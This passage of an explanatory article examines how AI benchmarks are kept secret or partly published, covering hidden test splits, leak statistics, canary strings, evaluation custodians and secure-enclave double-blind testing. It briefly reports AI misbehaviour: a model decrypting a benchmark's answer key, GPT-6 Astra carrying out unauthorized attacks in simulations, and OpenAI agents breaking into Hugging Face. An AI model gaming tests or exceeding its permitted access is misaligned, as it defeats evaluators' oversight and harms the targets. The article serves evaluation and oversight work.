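Independent audits are the best way to address errors. If 42% of a test's items are faulty, an auditor who checks 20 at random should find about eight, and will find two or fewer only about once in 500 audits. A small audit could have exposed FrontierMath's problems early, provided that the auditors recognized the mistakes. Even specialists can easily miss them, as Epoch AI's original estimate of 7% shows. Audits are most useful when the auditors solve the items themselves without seeing the official answers, and when the test's holder can't veto their report.

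Published methods and sample transcripts can show outsiders whether a test measures something sensible. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, withholds its live questions and their scoring guides but publishes its procedures, results and some examples. Another team could build a comparable set of questions and see whether it produced similar results. The developers also compared their panel of judge models with professional annotators, so readers have some evidence that the marking is sound.

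When a test is kept secret, outsiders can't rerun the exact items to check a particular score. A comparable set can't fully make up for this, because its items may be easier or harder. GUIGuard-Bench ties each private evaluation to a fixed version of the data, code, prompts and judge, which would let an auditor repeat the run later. But it releases only overall scores, so a company that disputes a result still has to persuade someone with access to the test to check it.

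Wohnig and colleagues propose to divide the holder's power among many people through a system called PeerBench, of which they have built a prototype. A contributor writes a private test and a scoring program, and registers a digital fingerprint of both. The models then take the test. At least three reviewers look at random portions, shown as images to discourage copying, and rate the quality from −1 to 2. The test's weight in the models' scores is

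max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100)),

where the reputation is the contributor's. Once a test retires, PeerBench publishes the items, reviews and models' responses, and never uses that test for new scores. In the full design, people who cheat also lose a deposit.

This would be an improvement on a single unaccountable curator, because outsiders would eventually see everything. The reviewing rules are less convincing. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 for a test that reviewers rate at zero. Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews. FrontierMath needed specialists who could spot wrong answers that everyone else had missed, but under these rules such a specialist would lose reputation for reporting one.

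PeerBench also needs a constant supply of new tests, and models that arrive at different times face different ones. Making every model wait for a shared exam date would be fairer but slower. The prototype instead scores new models immediately, and its designers accept that a model's first score may be too high if its maker saw some of the live items during an earlier model's test.

Proponents of secret tests answer the worry about bias with three safeguards: an exam board with rotating members from several institutions, published summaries of each test's topics and difficulty, and the release of every retired question. Releasing retired questions does the most to let outsiders check the other two safeguards, but questions that could help someone make a weapon can't be released, because they may be just as dangerous after they are retired. Only people approved by the test's holder can ever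 look for mistakes in those tests.

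## How can part of a test be published and the rest kept back?

The usual compromise is to publish some of a test's questions and take the official score from others that stay hidden. Outsiders can study the public questions, and a large drop from the public score to the hidden one may indicate a leak. This comparison is reliable only if both sets are large and equally hard, and several well-known tests don't meet one or both of these conditions. Other designs replace the questions regularly, or publish them in a form that discourages cheating or exposes it.

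### ARC-AGI's three sets

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private.

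ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. It has to send these tasks to outside servers, so it requires providers to agree not to keep any data, and it leaves web search off because a model's searches could leak the tasks. It accepts that some tasks may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. These precautions can also prevent a model from being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention.

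For the private set, contestants submit programs, and the organizers run them without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours. This protects the tasks well but excludes every model whose developer won't hand it over. The hardware and time limits also restrict how many tokens a model can use. One 27-billion-parameter model gets about 62,000 tokens per puzzle, enough for one long attempt but not the two the rules allow.

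During the 2025 ARC Prize contest, the public standings showed scores on the semi-private set, but prizes depended on scores on the private set. ARC Prize required winners to publish their code, and contestants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores. Anyone could therefore study how the winning programs worked without seeing the private tasks used to rank them.

### What a gap can mean

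In 2024 the foundation ran five systems on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on a new semi-private set. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, a 2020 contest winner | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

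ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 400 tasks in the public set and 100 in the semi-private set. With sets of this size, chance could explain Claude's seven-point drop but not icecuber's 22-point drop. Icecuber is a hand-written search program, so it could not have absorbed answers from web text. Its author may have tuned it to the public tasks, or those tasks may have been easier.

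ARC Prize concluded that the public tasks appeared easier, and promised to calibrate the sets in a later version. Greenblatt's system, in which GPT-4o wrote many candidate programs for each puzzle, scored no lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones. But there were only 100 hidden tasks, so the true drop could still be as large as ten points.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the foundation removed any evaluation task from the benchmark that fewer than two people had solved. All three sets therefore meet the same minimum standard, but a task passes whether two people out of ten can solve it or all ten can.

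ARC Prize also uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to look for leaks from the semi-private set. The public tasks are more likely to be in models' training data, so if semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But the gap can also narrow because models have improved, since memorised answers add little to a strong model's score.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. It has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so a developer who studies the public games learns less about the rest. The disadvantage is that a gap between public and hidden scores reveals little about leaks. Even the expected direction of the gap is unclear, because the launch paper called the public games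 "materially easier", but the foundation's testing policy now treats them as harder than the semi-private ones.

The foundation therefore keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. The public games are still useful for studying how models fail. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces and identifies three common kinds of mistake. The foundation also published its analysis tools.

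Developers can train models for a test's published format even when its games are kept private. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles.

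On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on that genre of game, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

### How large must the hidden set be?

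Suppose a model scores 85% on 1,000 public items and 80% on 200 hidden ones. To see whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce, divide it by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *n*₁ are the public score and number of public items, and *p*₂ and *n*₂ are the same for the hidden set. The standard error is √(0.1275/1000 + 0.16/200), or about 3.0 points, so the five-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally hard sets would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. With 500 hidden items, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the gap becomes about 2.4 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

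Researchers conventionally treat a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors as significant. With about 306 hidden items, an observed gap of five points would reach that level. But a true five-point gap will often look smaller in a particular test. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the group needs about 840 hidden items, so that five points equals about 2.8 standard errors.

Adding hidden items helps only up to a point, because the public score is also uncertain. If the true gap between the public and hidden scores were three points, the chance of detecting it would be below 80% even with an unlimited hidden set.

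Safety tests often need to detect gaps this small. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave unsafe answers to 2% of public requests, but its true rate was 5%. If the chemistry group hid half of its 300 dangerous requests, this difference would be 1.4 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the group would need about 585 dangerous requests in the public set and another 585 in the hidden set.

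A small hidden set is still useful because learning the public items doesn't improve its score. The group should base its safety judgement on that score and not treat a small gap between the public and hidden scores as proof that nothing leaked. However, with 150 hidden requests, an unsafe rate of about 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 10%, so the hidden score would not show whether the chatbot meets a 3% limit.

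Organizers can also require public and private scores to agree more closely than chance variation makes likely. ARC Prize verifies an outside entry on ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. For an entry that scores around 50% on two sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 6.5 points. If the sets were random draws from the same pool, an honest entry would fail this check nearly two-thirds of the time. Closely matched tasks would reduce the chance variation, but ARC Prize would have to measure by how much.

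### Making the two sets equally hard

The calculation assumes that the public and hidden items are equally hard. The surest way to achieve this is to write all the items first, then hide a random share. Any remaining difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the formula already accounts for. Braun recommends making this split while building the test, and releasing the reserved items separately or only to people who agree not to redistribute them.

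Writing new questions later to match the public ones is expensive, as Scale AI found with its arithmetic test GSM1k. Rewording the public questions would be cheaper, but a model may still benefit from having learnt the originals.

Similar items should go in the same set, because a model that learns one may learn the others. If the chemistry group has written five requests about the same poison, it should publish all five or keep all five back. The five also provide less independent evidence than five unrelated requests, so the group needs more items than the formula suggests.

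Random assignment lets developers see from the public half exactly what the hidden half is like. Training on imitations of the public items could then raise both scores equally, leaving no gap between them. ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of this by making its hidden games unfamiliar, but its public and hidden scores can't then be compared fairly. A group able to build three sets could publish one, hide a second drawn at random from the same pool, and hide a third written in a different style.

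SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's successor to the SWE-bench tests of software repair, has 731 public tasks and 858 withheld ones, drawn from different open-source projects, and 276 tasks from companies' private code. At the benchmark's launch in 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private-code tasks, a gap of about three standard errors. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors.

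GPT-5's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to contamination either, because companies' private code may be harder to repair than open-source code. The 858 withheld tasks match the public ones more closely, and there are enough of them for a useful comparison. At scores around 80%, which the best models have since reached on the public tasks, comparing the two sets would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about six points.

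AILuminate is one of the few split safety tests large enough to detect small gaps between practice and hidden results. MLCommons, an industry consortium, built it to test how chatbots respond to hazardous requests in 12 categories. Version 1.0, from December 2024, had 12,000 practice prompts, of which anyone could download a sample of 1,200, and 12,000 hidden prompts for official grades. With sets that large, a difference between unsafe rates of 2% and 5% would be more than 12 standard errors. With 1,000 prompts in each set, enough for a single category, it would still be about 3.7. Few academic groups could write that many prompts, and they have little reason to try because NeurIPS requires a paper to rest mainly on its public items.

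A hidden prompt is more likely to leak each time the test's keeper sends it to another company. The keeper can hold some prompts in reserve until it suspects a leak. If a model does much better on the regular hidden prompts than on the reserve, the regular ones have probably leaked. Each check uses up some of the reserve, because the company then receives those prompts too.

### Replacing the questions

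Another approach is to write new questions before models can learn the old ones. LiveBench, introduced in 2024, draws questions from recent sources and updates them monthly, as Vintar and colleagues describe. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each appeared. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems published after its training data ended.

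This protects a test from memorisation even when everyone can read the questions, but only until the next model is trained. It also depends on knowing when a model's training data ended, which companies may not disclose precisely. Even then, a model may have seen the answer to a new question, for example if a contest reuses a known problem.

The dates can also help reveal contamination. In 2024 LiveCodeBench reported that one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems the website LeetCode published from about September 2023, around when DeepSeek finished the model. Contamination is a likely reason, but newer problems may also be harder. Braun warns that sets divided by date usually differ in topic and vocabulary, so they don't make a fair comparison by themselves.

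Rewriting old questions is a poor substitute for finding new ones. Opoku and Banahene cite a comparison of twenty ways to update a benchmark. Among the methods that preserved the questions' meaning, none consistently made the benchmarks significantly more resistant to contamination.

News and contests supply new questions for LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, but not for a specialist test. *M-GATE*, a private test of grammar and translation that does not replace its items, shows how much work replacing questions can take. For the grammar part, in each of 30 languages, its developers asked three professional linguists to write at least 150 sentences in total. About one sentence in six failed a review by the other two linguists, and the developers kept 100 per language. Replacing the grammar sentences once by the same method would mean writing at least 4,500 new ones.

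Renewing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a model scores 70% on the spring questions and 62% on the autumn ones, and a newer model scores 74% on the autumn ones. If the autumn questions are eight points harder, the newer model might have scored about 82% in the spring. But if the older model had memorised some spring answers, the two sets may be equally hard, and the newer model's equivalent spring score is still 74%. Rerunning the older model doesn't show which explanation is right, and its developer may have withdrawn it by then. Keeping a few hidden questions in every edition would help, as long as they don't leak.

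Scores can differ greatly between versions of a test. OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and its smaller o3-mini scored 34.5%, but both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as mostly noise, so the new version did not separate these two models as the old one had.

A group that replaces items can publish the retired ones, which lets outsiders check the answers behind earlier scores. It should choose at random which items to retire. If the chemistry group retires 150 of its 600 items at random and readers find mistakes in 15 of them, about 10% of the remaining items are probably faulty too. If the group retires its worst items first, the published ones will make the rest look worse than they are. Developers can also use the retired items for practice.

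### Generators with secret seeds

A program can sometimes write the new items. It starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same items. Test developers can publish the program, keep the official seed secret during the test, and reveal it afterward so that anyone can regenerate and check the items.

One contest on the website AIcrowd uses this design. Each test item is a small neural network with random starting weights. *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a forum discussion about the contest, explains that the organizers will rerun the eligible entries on new networks generated from private seeds, and that only these reruns will decide the prizes. The organizers will choose the number of networks after they know which entries are eligible, so that they can tell close competitors apart.

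A generator can solve the problem of small hidden sets, because producing 10,000 items takes little more work than producing 100. But the seed must be hard to guess. If it is a four-digit number, a developer can generate all 10,000 possible tests in advance.

Even with a good seed, a developer can still run the public program with other seeds and train on millions of practice items. This may be fine for an arithmetic test, since a model that can solve any problem from the generator has learnt much of the skill. It is more dangerous for a refusal test. If the chemistry group's program inserts names of poisons into 40 standard sentences, a model can learn to refuse those sentences and still answer the same request in other words. The generator can also repeat a mistake across thousands of items, although outsiders can look for the mistake because the program is public.

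### Markers, passwords and licences

Authors who publish the whole test can still make it less likely to enter training data by accident. They can add a canary string, usually a long random sequence of characters, to the test's files, which helps developers filter those files out of their data. The string can also help detect failed filtering. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was probably trained on a document that contains the string, though that document may have been an article about the test rather than the test itself.

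A canary string is lost when somebody copies a question into a forum post without it. Few older tests have one. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, does, but Braun notes that the widely used MMLU, MATH and HellaSwag do not.

In 2023 Jacovi and colleagues proposed that test creators encrypt public test files and attach a licence that forbids redistribution in plain text. The password can be posted beside the file, because the encryption is meant to stop web crawlers, not people. Jacovi and colleagues also urged testers to demand that companies promise not to train on test data, and to refuse to test their models otherwise. ARC Prize now does something similar with its semi-private set.

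Encryption takes almost no effort and still works against a crawler that only collects text. It is much weaker against a model that can search the web and run code. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, decrypted the BrowseComp answer key. Encryption also fails once any user posts the decrypted questions elsewhere.

A licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but the test's creators could seldom prove a violation. Scale AI took a related approach with SWE-Bench Pro by choosing open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. It hoped companies would avoid training on such code, but the licences do not stop a developer who is willing to take the legal risk.

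### Scores above a known ceiling

Ishida and colleagues suggested in 2025 a way to publish a test and still detect models that have learnt the answer key. Test writers give each question several valid answers and choose one at random as the official answer. A model that hasn't seen the key can match that choice only by chance, so a score well above chance suggests that it has.

For example, the question might be "What is 17 × 6? Add either 0 or 1 to the result at random." Both 102 and 103 are valid, and the test's writers toss a coin to choose which goes in the key. However capable a model is, it should match the key only about half the time. If the question were harder, the key also wouldn't give away the solution, because someone who read 103 there couldn't tell whether the result before the random addition was 102 or 103.

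On 400 such questions, the ceiling is 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A perfect model that had never seen the key would score 56% or more less than 1% of the time. Now suppose a model can solve 90% of the questions and has memorised the official answers to 20% of them. Its expected score is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 56%,

which is strong evidence of a leak. But a model that can solve only 60% of the questions and has memorised the same 20% will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 44%. It has gained 14 points and stays below the ceiling. The method therefore catches contamination best in strong models, although memorised answers inflate weak models' scores most. A dishonest developer could also deliberately keep its model's score under 50%.

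Randomising the answers also makes the test less precise. Two models that can solve 90% and 80% of the questions will score about 45% and 40%, so the difference between them halves while the noise increases. Telling them apart with the same confidence takes nearly eight times as many questions. Randomising only some questions, and using those to detect leaks, could limit this loss of precision.

The method suits questions with exact answers. On the chemistry test, the right response to a dangerous request is to refuse, so the group would have to add an artificial choice to use the method, such as which of two words should begin the reply. That would make the prompts look less like messages from real users.

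### Publishing the method and a few samples

*M-GATE* goes furthest towards secrecy, withholding the test items in current use. In their place, it publishes about 10 to 20 unused grammar sentences per language and some sample translations. It also publishes the exact prompts, the rules for writing and choosing items, the scoring rubric, and results for 53 models in 82 configurations. Its developers plan to release a simplified harness as well.

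Readers can learn things from the published method that they could not learn from scores alone. For example, the linguists kept a sentence only if at least two of five chosen models got it wrong, which puts those models and related ones at a disadvantage. The developers estimated the effect by scoring models only on sentences that qualified without counting a particular model family's errors. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

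The samples are less informative because they are probably easier on average than the sentences in the test. The developers chose the hardest valid sentences for the test and took the samples from what was left. An outsider who ran a model on both sets therefore could not treat a gap in scores as evidence of a leak. If the developers had instead published a random share of the final sentences, readers would have had a fair sample, though the test would have been slightly smaller.

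The hidden sentences are also not completely secret. Some providers that receive them don't promise to keep them out of training, and more companies receive them every year. But the developers send the sentences without the answers, so a company would need a skilled linguist to work out which ones contain mistakes.

The table compares the designs. A group can combine several of them. For example, it could hide a random share of its items, encrypt the public ones, and publish a random selection of the hidden items when it retires them.

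| Design | Durability | What outsiders can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and hidden sets, divided at random | Good for the hidden set until it leaks; weak against training on similar items | All public items, as a fair sample of the hidden ones | Hundreds of extra items, and someone to run the hidden set |
| Public set and an unlike hidden set | Better against training on similar items | The format and the public items, but not the hidden set's difficulty | Little evidence about leaks from the gap between scores |
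| Dated new questions | Good for each edition until models train on it | Everything, if the authors publish each edition | Constant writing or collecting; poor comparison over time |
| Public generator with a secret seed | Good against memorised items; weak if models can learn the pattern | The program, and the exact items once the authors reveal the seed | Suitable only for items that a program can write and mark |
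| Release of retired items | No protection for released items; new ones must replace them | The items behind past scores | Regular replacements; unsafe for dangerous content |
| Canary string, encryption or licence | Some protection against accidents; little against deliberate misuse | Everything | Almost nothing |
| Random choice among valid answers | No protection against leaks, but a chance of detecting them | All questions and the published key | Many more questions for the same precision |
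| Published method and samples only | Good until the items leak through repeated testing | The procedure and a few items | No independent reruns; trust in the test's keeper |

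## Who runs confidential safety tests, and how do they reach proprietary models?

Government institutes and non-profit organizations run many of the confidential safety tests of AI models. To test a proprietary model, they usually have to send their questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer could read them. A contract can forbid this. In August 2026 Google and four other organizations announced that they had also tried a technical barrier, running a small Google model on secret prompts inside a secure enclave. The run succeeded, but nobody published a score, and the evaluator still had to trust Google in ways that a complete version of the design would not require.

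### What the custodians publish and withhold

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced models. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that it keeps the details of its methods confidential because someone who knew them could manipulate the results. UK AISI aims to publish only a selection of its results.

Outsiders can't read UK AISI's confidential test questions, but they can inspect much of the software that runs its tests. Other evaluators can use Inspect, its harness, and the institute has released Transect, an open-source tool for following what an AI agent did during a long test. It also publishes some findings, such as its September 2026 report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations, reaching its targets through software those targets relied on.

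UK AISI considers repeat testing essential for tracking how models' abilities and safeguards change. A test works poorly for this once developers have read it. UK AISI also argues that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise, some of which a government is unlikely to publish.

Complete secrecy would defeat part of the institute's purpose, though, because a company can hardly fix the flaws testers find without learning a good deal about how they found them. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give the institute access to models before release. The institute found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5. CEPA said these flaws would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release.

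CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, has published its procedures in unusual detail. NIST, which houses CAISI, published the old and new wording of rules that CAISI gives to models. On CVE-Bench, which tests models on attacking web applications, the old rule forbade models to look up any further details of a vulnerability. Human researchers often download a program's source code to study it, so the new rule allows that but still forbids looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. Readers can judge whether the change was fair without seeing the test tasks.

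CAISI accepts that commercial secrecy or a private benchmark can prevent an evaluator from publishing transcripts. It suggests that such an evaluator should at least describe the test's configuration and how it checked the transcripts for cheating. This is a much weaker safeguard than publishing the transcripts, because readers can't look for problems the evaluator missed.

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, publishes its hazard categories and a sample of practice prompts. It withholds the prompts used for official grades and keeps others in reserve. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon and Anthropic among the organizations whose staff have taken part in its working group on AI risk. Developers can argue about what should count as a violation, but they shouldn't know which prompts will test for it, so MLCommons has to keep the prompts from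 some of its own participants. According to *Double Blind Evals*, companies that supply prompts accept strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons does not share the prompts broadly with working group members.

METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, has also worked inside a company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR published their findings, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

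*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is better than nothing, but a reader who doubts OpenAI can't check it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to report enough for people to understand their results, trust them and use them responsibly. A custodian can meet much of this standard by describing its procedures, but it can offer only its own assurance or an auditor's that the hidden questions are good.

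### Paying for secret questions

Custodians can pay people to write confidential test questions, which earn little academic credit because nobody may read them. UK AISI ran a bounty programme that offered to pay successful applicants, whether individuals or organizations, to build tests of the risks from autonomous systems. It also offered to license agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The institute extended the deadline because more people were interested than it had expected, so some authors are evidently willing to do this work for pay.

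Custodians also buy tests through ordinary contracts. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, describes one for research and evaluations to support the institute. Bids were scored 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value.

People who write test prompts under strict non-disclosure terms like AILuminate's get little reward beyond the payment, because they can't show the prompts to a hiring committee and nobody will cite them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know that an AI company was paying for the work.

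If each item in the chemistry test takes an hour to write and check, and a chemist earns $100 an hour, the 600 items would cost $60,000. That is slightly more than a first prize in SafeBench, and replacing the items would cost another $60,000 each year. A doctoral student may value a NeurIPS paper that is cited for years more than a share of that money. A chemist in industry, who has little use for citations, would probably prefer the fee. Paying people to write confidential tests may therefore attract different authors than academic publishing does, and perhaps more practical ones.

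Anonymity also removes one incentive for care. Errors that readers find in a public benchmark embarrass the people named on it, but an anonymous contractor faces no such risk once the custodian has accepted the work. The custodian has to make up for this with its own checks, such as withholding part of the fee until each item passes a second expert's review.

### What audit laws ask for

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission annual independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. Auditors will check whether a company has met its obligations, which need not involve running a hidden test.

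Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

A developer that commissions its own audit presumably both chooses and pays the auditor. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, has suggested that companies could pool their money, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill. It accepts no cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

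Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that the new rules require security and privacy in audits but include little guidance on how to achieve them. An auditor with a secret test still needs a way to run it on a model that the company won't hand over.

### What the developer can see

The chemistry group would normally test a company's model through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send prompts to the company's servers. The model needs the prompts in readable form to answer them, so the company receives all 600 items that way. Encrypting them in transit doesn't hide them from the company, because it holds the decryption key.

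Outside testers usually protect their prompts with a no-logging agreement, in which the company promises not to store them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who all work for Google DeepMind, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such agreements and contracts have long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential. *Double Blind Evals*, which they also helped to write, warns that prompts could still leak into training data by accident.

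Neither publication gives an example of a no-logging agreement that failed. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study of 31 models as finding strong evidence of leaks in about half of them. But that study concerned leaked mathematics benchmark data, so it reveals little about prompts that a company received under contract.

Even a small risk adds up if a custodian uses the same prompts often. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of leaking the prompts (an invented figure, since nobody has published a real one). A custodian that tests 20 proprietary models a year would have about a one-in-three chance of a leak in the first year and a 70% chance within three years. Some companies also refuse to delete prompts, as ARC Prize discovered when it wanted to test Claude Fable 5.

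The group could avoid the API if the company sent it a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. This is simple for open-weight models, which the group can run in private. A proprietary developer has much more to lose, because anyone who stole the weights would have the product, including any dangerous abilities. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving readable frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. The paper says some evaluators get direct access for other kinds of tests, but mostly those with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

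So a secret test stops being useful sooner on proprietary models than on open ones. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing ways of testing proprietary systems don't adequately protect the privacy of both sides, especially that of evaluators. The table compares the options, including a secure enclave.

| Way of reaching the model | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see | What keeps the test secret |
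|---|---|---|---|
| API on ordinary terms | Every prompt and reply | Replies | The developer's general policies |
| API with a no-logging agreement | Every prompt and reply while the model handles it | Replies, sometimes more | A contract, and the developer's success in following it |
| Copy of the weights | Nothing, unless the evaluator shares it | The whole model | The evaluator's own security |
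| Secure enclave | Encrypted data only, if the design works | Replies, and any code the developer doesn't redact | The hardware, the cloud provider and software that both sides have checked |

### Deeper access and longer deadlines

Evaluators need access to the model as well as secrecy, and Charnock and colleagues sort that access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. The company may also switch off the model's safety filters or supply a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may let the evaluator train the model further. White-box access shows all the internal activity and the signals used in training.

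They argue that deeper access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. For example, suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it comply. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate from far fewer attempts how likely it is to begin with something other than a refusal.

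Deeper access also increases the risk to the company. For instance, an evaluator can use next-word probabilities to infer details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies provide deeper access through an API or on their own premises, while keeping control of the weights. This protects the developer but not the evaluator's secrets. If the chemistry group retrained the model through an API to see whether its refusals were easy to remove, the group would have to hand over its training examples as well as its test.

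Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The European code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators in a hurry can't easily design new tests, so they rely on existing tools, including public benchmarks. A tight release schedule can therefore defeat a custodian's purpose in writing secret questions. With longer access, however, the company may change the model before release, leaving the evaluator with results for a version that nobody will use.

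Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They think the lowest level may suit a minor update and the highest may suit a model whose abilities have increased sharply. The levels are a proposal, not an official reading of the code, but they would at least let an evaluator state how much it was able to examine.

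### How a double-blind test works

A double-blind test hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes several technologies for studying sensitive information, including zero-knowledge proofs and methods that let several parties compute a result without showing one another their data. *Double Blind Evals* uses secure enclaves, which are fast enough to run a commercial language model.

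The manufacturer of an enclave chip burns secret numbers into it and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so a cloud provider that removed the memory couldn't read a customer's data. But the encryption doesn't protect two customers of the same enclave from each other, since the software inside could pass one's data to the other.

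Suppose the chemistry group and an AI company want to run the 600-item test in an enclave. One of them rents and starts the machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.

As the enclave starts, each layer of its software, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test, takes a digital fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software should produce it, so the design relies on reproducible builds, meaning that anyone can turn the public source code into exactly the same files and get the same fingerprints. If somebody has swapped in different software, a single honest person who rebuilds the public code can expose the mismatch. The lowest layers are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the chip's maker for those.

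The group then asks for attestation, a report of the fingerprints, signed by the chip. It sends a random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected values. The report also contains a fresh public key, which ties the group's encrypted connection to this enclave. The company makes the same checks, and neither side sends any secrets until all the checks pass.

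Next, both sides must approve the code. Each can first offer a fake version of its model or test, so the other can write software that works with it. They then upload their real files and programs to the enclave, which runs nothing until both agree. Approval would be easy if each side could read all the code, but the company may regard the way it runs its model as a trade secret.

The solution is to allow redactions but restrict what the hidden code can do. A program called syft-restrict checks that hidden sections use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The chemistry group can therefore approve code it hasn't fully read, because that code can't send the 600 items to the company. The group can hide parts of its scoring method in the same way.

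Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the model on the items and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed. Hidden code that can't reach the network might still put information into the output, but the company can't use it if only the chemistry group receives the output. Finally, the enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

### Five questions for GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, the non-profit that develops this software, tried an early version with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret tests.

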